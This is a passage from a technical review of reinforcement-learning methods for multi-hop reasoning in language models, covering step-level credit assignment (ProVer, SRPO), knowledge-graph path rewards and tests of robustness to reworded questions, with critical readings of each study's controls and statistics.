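| Materials science | 14B | 29.4 | 37.5 | 39.3 |
| Materials science | 7B | 51.3 | 37.9 | 55.9 |
| Physics | 14B | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Physics | 7B | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

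Some of the large gaps may reflect unstable training. On CommonsenseQA, the standard deviation over three runs was 16.7 points for the 14B model trained with GRPO and 25.7 points for the 7B model trained with RRPO. On olympiad problems, the kind used in training, the 14B model scored 26.0% before training and between 25.0% and 25.7% after training with each of the three methods. The evidence for better reasoning is therefore weaker than the count of wins suggests.

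A coding experiment with the 7B model also suggests that choosing the step well helps. SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster and ended with a higher pass rate, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. Samanta and colleagues trained and tested on the same 383 problems, though with separate test cases, so the result tells us more about learning speed than generalization.

Claude Opus 4.5 then marked the first error in the reasoning behind each failed program. About half of SRPO's resets went back far enough to remove that error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of these cases, compared with 16.3% when the text the model kept still contained the error.

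On the coding task, SRPO generated 8% more tokens than GRPO, and RRPO generated 23% more. Training time rose more, by about 50% for both, because the second set of rollouts can't start until a rollout has failed and the trainer has chosen a step. With validation included, total time was 31% higher for SRPO and 53% higher for RRPO.

### Testing a judge's guess

SRPO applies one advantage to everything after the reset, so it doesn't separate the step at that point from the later ones. ProVer does, by resetting on both sides of a short segment. It uses a judge to choose the segment, but the judge's opinion never becomes a reward. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe three stages:

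1. The judge compares the shortest successful rollout in a group with the failed ones and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference.
2. The trainer restores the state before the segment and the state after it, and the model writes eight continuations from each.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the trainer adds the difference to the advantage of the tokens in that segment. Otherwise nothing changes.

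Suppose two of eight rollouts answer the *Revenant* question correctly. Jung and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In one successful rollout, the judge proposes the search that found *Titanic*. If two of eight continuations succeed when started before that search and six of eight succeed when started after it, the success rate rises by 0.50. The search's tokens then get an advantage of 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, while the rest of the rollout stays at 0.75.

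ProVer gives extra credit only within successful rollouts, so a rollout in the same group that narrowly failed would keep its negative advantage on every token, including those that name DiCaprio.

Jung and colleagues trained models with two and four billion parameters on household tasks, online shopping and search questions. The smaller model's average success rate was 59.4% with ProVer and 54.1% with GRPO, and the larger model's was 64.4% with ProVer and 60.1% with GRPO. The search test, SearchQA, has 400 questions from seven datasets, and 250 of the questions come from multi-hop datasets.

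| Method | What it adds to GRPO | 2B on SearchQA (%) | 4B on SearchQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| GRPO, matched budget | More ordinary rollouts | 37.8 | 41.2 |
| SPO-chain | Continuations from fixed points in successful rollouts | 27.7 | 39.9 |
| CriticSearch | A judge's verdict on each step, used as credit | 38.5 | 43.5 |
| ProVer, random segments | Continuations around a random segment | Not tested | 42.8 |
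| ProVer | Continuations around the judge's segment | 39.8 | 47.0 |

The controls suggest that extra ordinary rollouts account for about half of the gain with the smaller model. With the larger model they add almost nothing, while testing random segments adds about 2 points and letting the judge choose the segments adds another 4. Random segments raised the success rate in 19.5% of tests, compared with 62.5% for segments the judge chose.

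It is uncertain how much the judge contributes. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini for the main results. When they replaced it with the larger GPT-5.4, the four-billion-parameter model scored 43.8% on SearchQA, only one point higher than with random segments. With a nine-billion-parameter judge, it scored 45.8%. The scores show no clear relation to the judge's size, which suggests that part of the difference is chance. The combined score also doesn't show whether questions with more hops gained more.

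ProVer takes little compute compared with testing every reasoning step. On SearchQA, it generated 17% more tokens than GRPO, and the judge cost about six cents per training step. Each training step took about 62% longer, at 2.25 minutes instead of 1.39.

ProVer's credit estimate is biased, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The difference between the success rates before and after a given segment is unbiased, but ProVer keeps only positive differences. If the true success rate is 25% at both points, sampling error alone gives the segment an average bonus of roughly 0.09.

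### When almost every continuation fails

A model can't learn from resets to a state where it always fails. In Samanta and colleagues' coding runs, only 3.9% of continuations succeeded at the start of training, and 87.5% of the reset groups had four identical results, mostly failures. By the end, 12.5% of continuations succeeded and 65.6% of the groups had identical results.

On long chains, how much a reset helps depends on where it occurs, because a continuation has to complete only the remaining hops. If a model gets each hop of a ten-hop question right with probability 0.6, all eight continuations fail 92% of the time when they start after one correct hop, but only 3% of the time when they start after eight. But only about one rollout in 60 gets the first eight hops right. A trainer with a gold chain could supply those eight hops and work backward from there, but this uses the labels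 that resets were supposed to replace.

ProVer needs at least one success in a group before it can propose a segment, and it skips groups where half or more succeed. Under the same assumptions, 66% of groups qualify on two-hop questions, 47% on five-hop questions and 5% on ten-hop questions. Even when a ten-hop group qualifies, the first hop can't get much credit, because it raises the chance of success only from 0.6% to 1%, and eight continuations on each side will almost never detect that difference.

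This small credit is correct by Zhang's definition of causal credit but a poor guide to what the model should learn first. A per-hop label can show that the model found the correct actor even when the rollout fails at every later hop. Labels are hardest to replace in rollouts like these.

Resets also work only if the trainer can restore the earlier state. That was possible on SearchQA, which uses a stored copy of Wikipedia from 2018, so the same query can return the same passages. On the live web, a page may change or disappear between the original rollout and the continuations, and the comparison would then reflect that change as well as the model's decision.

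Continuations can replace per-hop labels if the trainer cares only about the answer, the question has just a few hops, the model sometimes answers it correctly, and the state can be restored. They can't ensure that the reasoning is right. If the model names the wrong actor but would still guess the correct answer, James Cameron, continuations from that step won't reveal the error. Uesato and colleagues' distinction between correct answers and correct reasoning still applies, so a trainer who wants the model to identify the actor correctly has to check the actor.

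## Do models trained this way follow longer chains?

Several teams have trained models with step rewards on short chains and tested them on longer ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning may also improve accuracy on long chains, so measuring the effect of step rewards requires a control model trained the same way but rewarded only for its answers. Few teams included one.

### From three hops to five

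Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, ran this kind of test in medicine. They took paths from the Unified Medical Language System, a knowledge graph that links diseases, symptoms and drugs, and had a language model write a four-option clinical question for each path. The 24,660 training questions use paths of one to three hops, and the 3,675 test questions use paths of two to five.

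A 14-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate worked solutions to 19,660 of the questions, then trained with GRPO on the other 5,000. The control model learned to imitate worked solutions to all 24,660, so both models were trained on the same questions.

The reward combines the answer with a score for naming what lies on the path:

coverage = path words that appear in the reasoning / all path words

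path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if the reasoning names at least two path entities, 1.5) × repetition factor

total reward = path reward + 0.1 for a right answer, or path reward − 1 for a wrong one

The path words are the words in the entities' names, so the reward doesn't depend on the relations between entities or on their order. Kansal and Jha say the two-entity minimum discourages trivial matches, although a response that names only one entity still earns the coverage part of the reward. The repetition factor lowers the reward for a response that repeats itself.

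On the *Revenant* question, the path has four entities: *The Revenant*, DiCaprio, *Titanic* and James Cameron. If each name counts as one word and no response repeats itself, the rewards are:

| Rollout | Path entities named | Path reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Right answer from memory | 2 (*The Revenant*, Cameron) | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Right film, wrong director | 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
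| Near-miss | 2 (*The Revenant*, DiCaprio) | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Complete failure | 1 (*The Revenant*) | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Even the response that fails completely gets some reward for repeating a name from the question. The near-miss gets more, as it does under E-GRPO. This is also partial credit, because GRPO applies the total reward to the whole response.

The model trained with GRPO scored 7.5 points higher than the control on four-hop questions and 11.1 points higher on five-hop questions. Kansal and Jha call this widening gap a hallmark of genuine compositional learning. The gain over the whole test was 7.7 points (from 75.95% to 83.62%), so the four-hop gain was about average and only the five-hop gain was well above it.

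### What the path reward adds

The control in this comparison had no reinforcement learning, so the gains could come from the answer reward, the path reward or both. An appendix separates the two rewards using an eight-billion-parameter model, but it gives accuracy only over the whole test, not by number of hops.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 70.9 |
| GRPO, path reward only | 79.3 |
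| GRPO, answer reward only (1 or 0) | 79.5 |
| GRPO, answer reward only (0.1 or −1) | 79.5 |
| GRPO, path reward and answer reward (1 or 0) | 68.0 |
| GRPO, path reward and answer reward (0.1 or −1) | 82.2 |

The answer reward alone added 8.7 points over supervised training, and the path reward added another 2.7, so about three quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning came without the path reward. If the same is true of the larger model, most of its gain on long chains would also come from the answer reward.

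Even the 2.7-point gain is uncertain, because of the result in the second-last row. Kansal and Jha suggest that combining the rewards is unstable unless wrong answers carry a penalty. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers matters, not whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1. That gap is 1 point in one version and 1.1 in the other. When the answer is the only reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels even that difference, and the two runs did score the same. When the path reward is added, the larger gap gives the answer 10% more weight, yet accuracy rose by 14 points. It seems more likely that accuracy varies a lot between training runs. If so, a single run of each version can't establish a gain of 2.7 points.

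Kansal and Jha sampled only two rollouts per question, which also put the answer reward at a disadvantage. If the two rollouts get different rewards, their advantages are equal and opposite, however small the difference. If the rewards tie, the question gives no update. Under the answer reward, they tie whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. The model got 71% of test questions right before GRPO. If it did equally well on the training questions, the rollouts would tie on at least 59% of them. The path reward breaks most of these ties. Sampling more rollouts per question would also have broken some of them, without using the path.

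Adding the path reward lowered scores when Kansal and Jha skipped supervised training and applied GRPO directly to the original model. For runs with 5,000, 10,000 and 24,660 questions, the model scored 69.4%, 67.6% and 70.2% on the answer reward alone, and 67.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% when the path reward was added. The path reward may therefore help only a model that already knows the subject.

### Are the five-hop questions harder?

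The 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.3% on five-hop questions, its highest score at any length. Subtracting the reported gain gives the control about 78% on the same questions, also above its average of 76%. The number of hops in the path is therefore probably a poor measure of how many steps a solver has to take, because accuracy would drop on longer chains if every hop added another chance of error.

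One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, is having chemotherapy and struggling to eat, and her oncologist is considering treatments to build muscle. The question asks which factor matters most, and the correct answer is the risk that anabolic steroids would harm a pregnancy. The five-hop path goes from Ewing's sarcoma through brain neoplasms, hydroxycarbamide (a cancer drug) and pregnancy to oxandrolone, an anabolic steroid.

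The model answered correctly without mentioning brain neoplasms or hydroxycarbamide. It went through the four options one at a time and judged how serious each risk was. A doctor would probably do the same, since knowing about brain tumours doesn't help to answer the question. Kansal and Jha use the example to illustrate how the model combines facts, but answering the question requires only one or two of the path's five hops.

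Knowledge graphs can easily produce long paths in which no hop depends on the one before. For example, two drugs may be neighbours because both treat the same disease. Trivedi and colleagues' connectedness test deletes an earlier answer and checks whether the later question becomes unanswerable. It would remove many questions built from such paths.

The model hadn't simply memorised the chains. Only 1% of test questions share three consecutive facts with any training question, and accuracy on those was 78.4%, slightly below the 82.0% on questions that share none. Most test questions share at least one fact with the training set, as they should in a test of whether a model can combine familiar facts in new ways.

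### The same method in other subjects

In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, Stephen and Jha (2026) built a graph of 19,755 facts from a single textbook. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions to one- and two-hop questions, then applied GRPO to 5,000 more two-hop questions. Their path reward is similar, but they give it only for correct answers. The test has 1,000 questions at each chain length.

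| Training | Three hops (%) | Four hops (%) | Five hops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| Supervised | 88.7 | 88.3 | 84.8 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 90.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |

Here accuracy does fall with length, so the number of hops seems to be a better guide to difficulty than in the medical test. GRPO reduced the drop in accuracy per extra hop from 1.95 points to 1.35, and Stephen and Jha conclude that path rewards "install a distinct chaining mechanism". But a model that made fewer mistakes at each hop would show the same pattern. The gain at five hops is also only 1.2 points larger than the gain at three, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions at each length. Stephen and Jha did not train a version with the answer reward alone.

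The largest gain comes from *One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence* (Behl, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Princeton. Behl made 119,006 one- and two-hop questions from a database of chemical compounds and tested models on 13,499 three-hop questions. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% before training, 52.1% after supervised training and 70.4% after GRPO with answer and path rewards. A 14-billion-parameter model that had only supervised training rose from 42.8% to 57.0%, so GRPO helped the smaller model outscore the larger one.

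The thesis's abstract doesn't show how much of the 18.3-point gain from GRPO came from rewarding the steps, because it reports no run with the answer reward alone. In the medical ablation, the answer reward accounted for most of the improvement, and the same could be true here. The test questions also require only one more hop than the training questions.

### Learning the single hops first

*Repair Before Reinforce* tests whether a model benefits more from GRPO if it first learns the individual facts thoroughly. Every reinforcement learning run used both rewards, so the paper doesn't separate their effects either.

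The experiment uses two graphs of about 6,000 facts each, one for diabetes and one for gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. A 14-billion-parameter model first trained on one-hop questions covering every fact. A language-model judge then reviewed the questions the model still got wrong, removed faulty facts and had faulty questions rewritten. The model also trained on extra questions about the facts it hadn't learned. After nine or ten rounds of correction and retraining, it answered every remaining one-hop validation question correctly.

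GRPO then trained either the repaired or the unrepaired model on about 5,500 one- and two-hop questions. The paper repeats the experiment with and without related facts in the training and test questions, which gives eight comparisons at each length. The table shows the average number of points GRPO added.

| Starting model | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
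| Repaired | +1.7 | +2.0 | +1.8 |

GRPO helped the repaired models more in almost every comparison. The gains don't grow with chain length, though, so they only weakly support the idea that path rewards matter most on long chains. There was also little room to improve, since the original model already got 81 to 91% of these questions right before any training, and the best repaired models exceeded 98% on three-hop questions.

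Repair alone improved accuracy on long chains only slightly. For the basic gastroparesis model, one-hop accuracy rose from 97.3% to 100%, but five-hop accuracy rose only from 89.8% to 90.9%. If missing facts had caused all the errors, the five-hop errors would have disappeared too. Either the model still made errors combining facts it had learned, or the 100% overstates how many of the facts it had learned, because the repair targeted the facts behind the validation questions it had answered incorrectly.

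The path reward may have produced much of the gain, but it would take a run with the answer reward alone to confirm this. As in the first medical experiment, each question had only two rollouts, and only right answers could earn the path reward. A right answer therefore always beat a wrong one, with or without the path reward, and two wrong answers always tied, so the path reward could change the update only when both answers were right. These models were so accurate that both answers were probably right for most questions, and most updates would then have favoured whichever response named more of the path.

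### Moving the answer options

A model can do well on multiple-choice questions by exploiting the order of the options. To check for this, Kansal and Jha shuffled the wrong options and left the right one in place. Accuracy fell from 83.62% to 82.45% for the model trained with GRPO and from 75.95% to 74.91% for the control. Both models lost about one percentage point, so the path reward didn't make the model more robust to reordering. Kansal and Jha attribute much of this stability to the training data. Their test can't detect a preference for a particular letter, because the right answer keeps its letter.

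*Repair Before Reinforce* uses a stricter version that moves all four options. Most scores changed by about a point or less, and the paper concludes that the models are reasonably stable. But the gains from GRPO are only a point or two, so even small changes matter. The next table shows the basic gastroparesis model's gains, in points, before and after shuffling, on questions without the related facts.

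| Starting model | Three hops | Four hops | Five hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | +0.20 → −0.85 | +1.21 → −0.19 | +0.15 → −1.15 |
| Repaired | +1.67 → +0.88 | +1.95 → +0.32 | +1.65 → +0.17 |

On these questions, shuffling the answer options nearly eliminated the repaired model's gain at five hops and turned the unrepaired model's gains into losses. The models without GRPO did slightly better after shuffling and those with GRPO did slightly worse, so the GRPO models may have learned something about the order of the options during that training. The pattern didn't hold on gastroparesis questions written with related facts, where shuffling raised the repaired model's five-hop gain from 2.2 points to 3.0.

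### Rewarding the reasoning or only the answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained models on puzzles that describe a network in words and ask either whether two points are connected or what the shortest path between them is. The solution-based reward mainly gives a point for the right answer. The process-based reward also checks the written reasoning against the network and subtracts two points for connections or distances that the model made up. Both include small rewards for correct formatting.

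The table gives accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds after GRPO, with the solution-based reward first and the process-based reward second.

| Model | Connected or not (%) | Shortest path (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, after supervised training | 96.2 → 94.6 | 64.8 → 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without supervised training | 91.2 → 95.0 | 72.2 → 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after supervised training | 94.2 → 93.8 | 24.2 → 93.2 |

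The process-based reward made a large difference on shortest-path problems but little difference on questions about whether two points are connected. To find a shortest path, the model has to compare routes and add up distances, so one invented connection can make the answer wrong. A yes-or-no answer can still be right when the reasoning contains a mistake.

Part of the advantage may come from more stable training. The solution-based reward lowered Llama's shortest-path score from 50.4% after supervised training to 24.2%, and Zhang and colleagues report that performance fluctuated a lot during these runs. They found little difference between the two rewards when they used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on stored pairs of better and worse responses instead of new rollouts.

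The advantage disappeared on other kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on eight benchmarks of multi-hop questions, everyday reasoning and planning, without training on any of them. They compared the rewards under GRPO on two models, each trained with and without the supervised stage, which gives 32 comparisons. The process-based reward scored higher in 17 and the solution-based reward in 15.

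Two of the benchmarks, StrategyQA and Knowledge Crosswords, are close to the chains in the earlier sections. In Knowledge Crosswords, a model fills in missing entities that have to satisfy several linked facts. The process-based reward did better in six of the eight comparisons on these benchmarks, usually by less than two points. But neither reward significantly improved on the original models, and training that began with the supervised stage made the models much worse. For example, Qwen scored 50.4% on Knowledge Crosswords before training, and 24.8% or 23.2%, depending on the reward, after supervised training and GRPO.

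To see why, Zhang and colleagues broke the questions into single steps and asked Qwen each step separately. On StrategyQA, when the model got every step right, it still got the full question wrong 25% to 46% of the time, depending on the training. In at least half of the cases where it got the full question right, it got one of the steps wrong. It may have guessed those answers or reached them by a different route. Rewarding sound reasoning on puzzles didn't teach it to combine facts reliably on these questions.

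Some attempts to reward reasoning steps have failed even on the tasks used for training. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of many such rewards on three sizes of model and two datasets. The researchers divided the reasoning by sentence, by line or by marked step, and scored the steps with a language-model judge, by matching intermediate values or by measures of the model's uncertainty. They also gave the reasoning and the answer separate rewards, each applied to its own tokens. None of these methods produced a useful training signal, and plausible rewards looked very different for different tasks, such as linear algebra and logical inference. Questions from a knowledge graph reduce this difficulty because every path through the graph comes with a list of entities to match.

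The final table lists the experiments in this section that report a gain. Only two of them include a control trained with the answer reward alone, and neither gives separate results for chains longer than those in training.

| Experiment | Training hops | Test hops | Control | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansal and Jha, 14B | 1–3 | 4 and 5 | Supervised training | 7.5 and 11.1 |
| Kansal and Jha, 8B | 1–3 | 2–5 combined | GRPO with answer reward | 2.7 |
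| Stephen and Jha, 14B | 1–2 | 3, 4 and 5 | Supervised training | 2.0, 1.6 and 3.2 |
| Behl, 7B | 1–2 | 3 | Supervised training | 18.3 |
| *Repair Before Reinforce*, 14B, repaired | 1–2 | 3, 4 and 5 | Supervised training and repair | 1.7, 2.0 and 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B and 8B | Not controlled | Same kinds of puzzle | GRPO with answer reward | 11.5 to 34.3 |

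## Do the gains hold when questions are worded harder?

The tests on longer chains added hops but kept roughly the same style of question. Researchers test wording in five main ways, each of which keeps the chain the same but changes how the text describes it. The table applies each to the *Revenant* question, assuming the model also gets a passage containing the facts.

| Change | Example | Extra hops |
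|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Who made the 1997 film whose star won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*?" | None |
| Reordered facts | The passage names the director of *Titanic* before it mentions the Oscar | None |
| Renamed entities | *Titanic* becomes "Film 8392" throughout | None |
| Irrelevant facts | The passage adds that Alejandro Iñárritu directed *The Revenant* | None |
| Description instead of a name | *The Revenant* becomes "the 2015 film about a trapper mauled by a bear" | Usually one |

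Renaming works only when the text supplies the facts, because a name like "Film 8392" can't be looked up. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question is milder than any of these changes, since it doesn't change the wording of the question.

### How a description adds a hop

"Who directed the 1997 film starring Leonardo DiCaprio?" has two hops. Replacing his name with "the actor who won the Best Actor Oscar for *The Revenant*" adds a third, and then replacing *The Revenant* with a description adds a fourth. The answer is James Cameron each time, so it's easy to treat the four-hop question as a harder wording of the two-hop one.

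Longer chains are harder in themselves, so a model will usually do worse on the last question than on the first, even if it has no trouble with descriptions. If training makes the model more reliable at every hop, it can improve more on the last question than on the first and seem to have become better at handling descriptions.

The number of hops that rewording adds can also depend on the model. "Who was behind the camera on the 1997 picture whose male lead later took an Academy Award for playing a trapper mauled by a bear?" no longer names *The Revenant*, although it reads like a paraphrase. A model that identifies that film first takes four hops, while one that connects the role directly with DiCaprio takes three.

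A fair test would compare questions that use descriptions with plainly worded questions that have the same number of hops. E-GRPO's results on obfuscated search questions lack that comparison, so they can't separate better reading of descriptions from better chaining.

### One line of people, described in several ways

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing the wording without hiding any names. Each question describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people, with one statement for each pair of neighbours, in random order. It then asks for a yes or no answer on whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other.

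| Presentation | How it differs |
|---|---|
| Original | Every statement has the form "Amy is in front of Bob" |
| Equivalent | Some statements become "Bob is behind Amy", and the order changes |
| Reshuffled | Only the order changes |
| Fully rewritten | Every statement takes the "behind" form |

They define a model as competent at the task only if it answers correctly in every presentation and at every length. Average accuracy can hide failures of this kind. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the equivalents, but it got both versions right in only 54.6% of pairs. Some of this inconsistency is unrelated to wording. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the same question twice, its answers agreed 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% when they sent an original and its equivalent.

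They also separated the effect of reordering from that of rewording. The table gives accuracy averaged over all lengths.

| Presentation | GPT-4.1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| Reshuffled | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| Fully rewritten, same order | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| Fully rewritten and reshuffled | 84.1 | 82.9 |

Reordering the statements made almost no difference, but rewriting all of them lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Changing the vocabulary had less predictable effects. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell to 70.9%, but Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

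The order in which a question lists names can matter a great deal if a model has learned to exploit it. An earlier version of the question generator listed people in the order they stood in line. A model fine-tuned on those questions scored at least 99% on lines of up to 2,048 people. Once the names were listed in random order, the model scored 62.3% on the original questions, only about five points more than before fine-tuning.

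The models in the table answered with little or no reasoning. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the originals and 99.4% on the equivalents, over lines of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the equivalents, but the statements to rewrite were also chosen differently in that test, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

### What training on correct answers achieved

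Jiang and Zhai then trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 600 orderings of 16 to 128 entities, twice, with different random seeds. The training questions used 19 relations, such as taller and shorter, but none about places in a line. They tested the model on "in front of" and "behind", and on twelve relations held out of training. Guessing would get 50% of the answers right.

| Test | Training | Original (%) | Equivalent (%) | Same answer to both (%) |
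|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front of / behind | None | 55.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| In front of / behind | GRPO, seed 42 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 73.3 |
| In front of / behind | GRPO, seed 43 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
| Twelve held-out relations | None | 61.4 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Twelve held-out relations | GRPO, seed 42 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| Twelve held-out relations | GRPO, seed 43 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 81.3 |

Most of the gain remained when the questions were worded harder. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 22 to 27 points on the original questions and by 22 to 25 points on their equivalents. Supervised fine-tuning reached 100% on the relations used in its training but hardly changed accuracy on "in front of" and "behind". This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is the better method, because the two used different data and training budgets.

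The improvement didn't extend to the longest lines. To measure consistency there, Jiang and Zhai correct for the agreement that chance would produce:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

chance = q² + (1 − q)²

Here q is the share of yes answers. A model that always answered correctly would score 1, and one whose answers to the two presentations were unrelated would score about 0. On "in front of" and "behind", the seed-42 model scored −0.12 with 256 people, −0.11 with 512 and −0.20 with 1,024, so its answers to the two presentations agreed less often than unrelated answers would.

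The questions have a shortcut, so these failures don't show that the model lost track of a long chain. If Amy stands at one end of the line, only one statement mentions her. If that statement puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the front. The model has to find that statement among 1,023, but it doesn't have to follow the others. Jiang and Zhai therefore treat length as a measure of how much the model has to read, not how many steps it has to take.

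### A bonus for consistent answers

The reward in these runs also included a bonus for giving the same answer to different presentations:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus ½ × bonus

bonus = a − [q² + (1 − q)²], or 0 if this is negative

The model answered each of the four presentations four times. Here a is the share of answers to the other three presentations that match the answer being scored, and q is the share of yes answers among all sixteen.

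This bonus had no effect on training. Suppose the correct answer is yes, and the model gets three of four answers right on one presentation and ten of twelve across the other presentations. The bonus raises the reward for a right answer on the first presentation from 1 to about 1.07, while a wrong answer still gets 0. But GRPO compares the four answers to a presentation only with one another, and it divides the differences from their mean reward by the standard deviation, which cancels the larger gap between right and wrong answers. The advantages are +0.58 for a right answer and −1.73 for a wrong one, with or without the bonus.

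All the gains in the table therefore came from rewarding correct answers, and from very few updates. In the seed-42 run, only 28 of 600 training steps changed the model, because in the other steps the four answers to each presentation were all the same.

Jiang and Zhai then compared all sixteen answers in one group and stopped dividing by the standard deviation, so that the bonus could have an effect. The bonus still changed the direction of the update by only about three degrees. The majority answer was nearly always correct, so rewarding agreement was almost the same as rewarding correctness. Compared with the same method without the bonus, the share of matching answers on the twelve relations rose by 1.8 points with one seed and 0.2 with the other. Changing only the seed moved that share by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the bonus has no clear benefit.

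Neither reward scored individual hops, because the model answered yes or no without writing out its steps. But outcome rewards on varied wordings raised accuracy on unfamiliar relations by more than 20 points, a gain that step rewards would need to beat.

### Checking what the model took from the text

Rewording a question makes the facts harder to extract but doesn't change what follows from them. On CLUTRR's family stories, extraction can be the harder part. *Attention at Absolute Zero* adds a separate reasoning module to a seven-billion-parameter language model. When the module receives the correct family graph, it solves every story with five to ten relations. When the language model has to read the relations from the story, the module solves only 34.6% of the test stories. The language model got 88.6% of the stated relations right, but it named a relation for 31% of the pairs of people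 with no stated relation. Training the reading stage raised accuracy on the stories to 64.6%.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIN*, reward the reading stage directly. Their system reads a description of a network, such as a town's streets and distances, and writes it out as a list of links. A program then computes the answer, for instance the shortest route between two places. If the response has a valid format, the reward is

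reward = answer reward + (links in both graphs / links in either graph)

where the two graphs are the model's and the true one. A link counts as correct only if its two ends and its weight (here the distance) are right. If the text describes ten links and the model gets nine right but misreads the distance of the tenth, nine links are in both graphs and eleven in at least one, so the second term is 9/11, or 0.82.

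Yuan and colleagues wrote eight questions for each network by combining two styles with four kinds of name. One style states the problem in standard mathematical terms. The other puts it in a story with irrelevant details, for example about someone walking a sick sibling to hospital. The names are plain labels, random numbers, meaningful names or a messy mixture that includes aliases. A program writes the questions from templates, so every version describes the same network.

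They trained a four-billion-parameter model, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, and removed parts of the method in turn. In the table, the style gap is the difference in accuracy between the standard and story versions. The spread across names is a standard deviation, calculated from the variances in the paper.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Style gap (points) | Spread across names (points) | Graphs exactly right (%) |
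|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 97.3 |
| No graph reward | 84.7 | 11.1 | 1.2 | 63.1 |
| No varied names in training | 79.2 | 4.1 | 5.8 | Not reported |

The graph reward was the best protection against the change of style, and varied names in training were the best protection against renaming. If the standard versions are the easier half of the questions, these figures imply that the graph reward added about 7 points on them and about 17 on the stories. A reward that only made the model more accurate in general would be less likely to produce such an uneven gain.

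However, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer made the model worse. After training on worked examples alone, the model scored 89.1% and got 90.2% of graphs exactly right. Reinforcement learning then lowered these figures to 84.7% and 63.1%. Part of the graph reward's apparent benefit may therefore come from preventing this decline.

The same figures may explain why checking the answer can miss misreadings. Without the graph reward, 36.9% of graphs contained an error but only 15.3% of answers were wrong. So in at least a fifth of the questions, the model got the right answer from a faulty graph, and an answer reward reinforces that faulty reading. A faulty graph can easily give the right answer on a shortest-route problem, because a missing street makes no difference unless the best route uses it.

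The same thing can happen on the *Revenant* question, which asks for a film that stars DiCaprio and came out in 1997. A model that overlooks the year and picks his most famous film still answers James Cameron. Checking the conditions the model extracted would catch the omission. The check could also use the same reference for every paraphrase, because paraphrasing doesn't change the conditions.

On kinds of stories left out of training, the full method scored 88.0%, compared with 73.3% after training on the worked examples alone. An appendix gives a lower figure for the full method, 81.3% on 960 questions of this kind. Both figures are below the model's accuracy on familiar kinds of stories.

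The graph score rates the whole graph at once, so it is not a per-hop reward. The main version of the method makes the credit more local by branching rollouts where the model is uncertain and comparing the branches, but plain GRPO with the same reward did almost as well, at 96.5%. A program computes the answer, so the model doesn't have to chain facts together itself. Even if it did, the chains would mostly be short, because the two points farthest apart in a test network are usually only two or three links from each other.

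### When the text contains irrelevant facts

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested a similar reward on text with distracting material. They asked models to copy or paraphrase the useful information into a marked section. A judge model gave a point if this section matched a reference, in addition to the outcome reward for the answer. They used GRPO to train three models with and without this reward, and tested them on eleven datasets. The table gives accuracy on MuSiQue, first with the outcome reward alone and then with both rewards.

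| Model | Random documents (%) | Unrelated chat history (%) | Misleading text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6 → 63.2 | 56.0 → 56.8 | 22.4 → 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6 → 53.7 | 44.0 → 44.0 | 34.3 → 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.6 → 69.4 | 67.1 → 66.5 | 50.3 → 51.9 |

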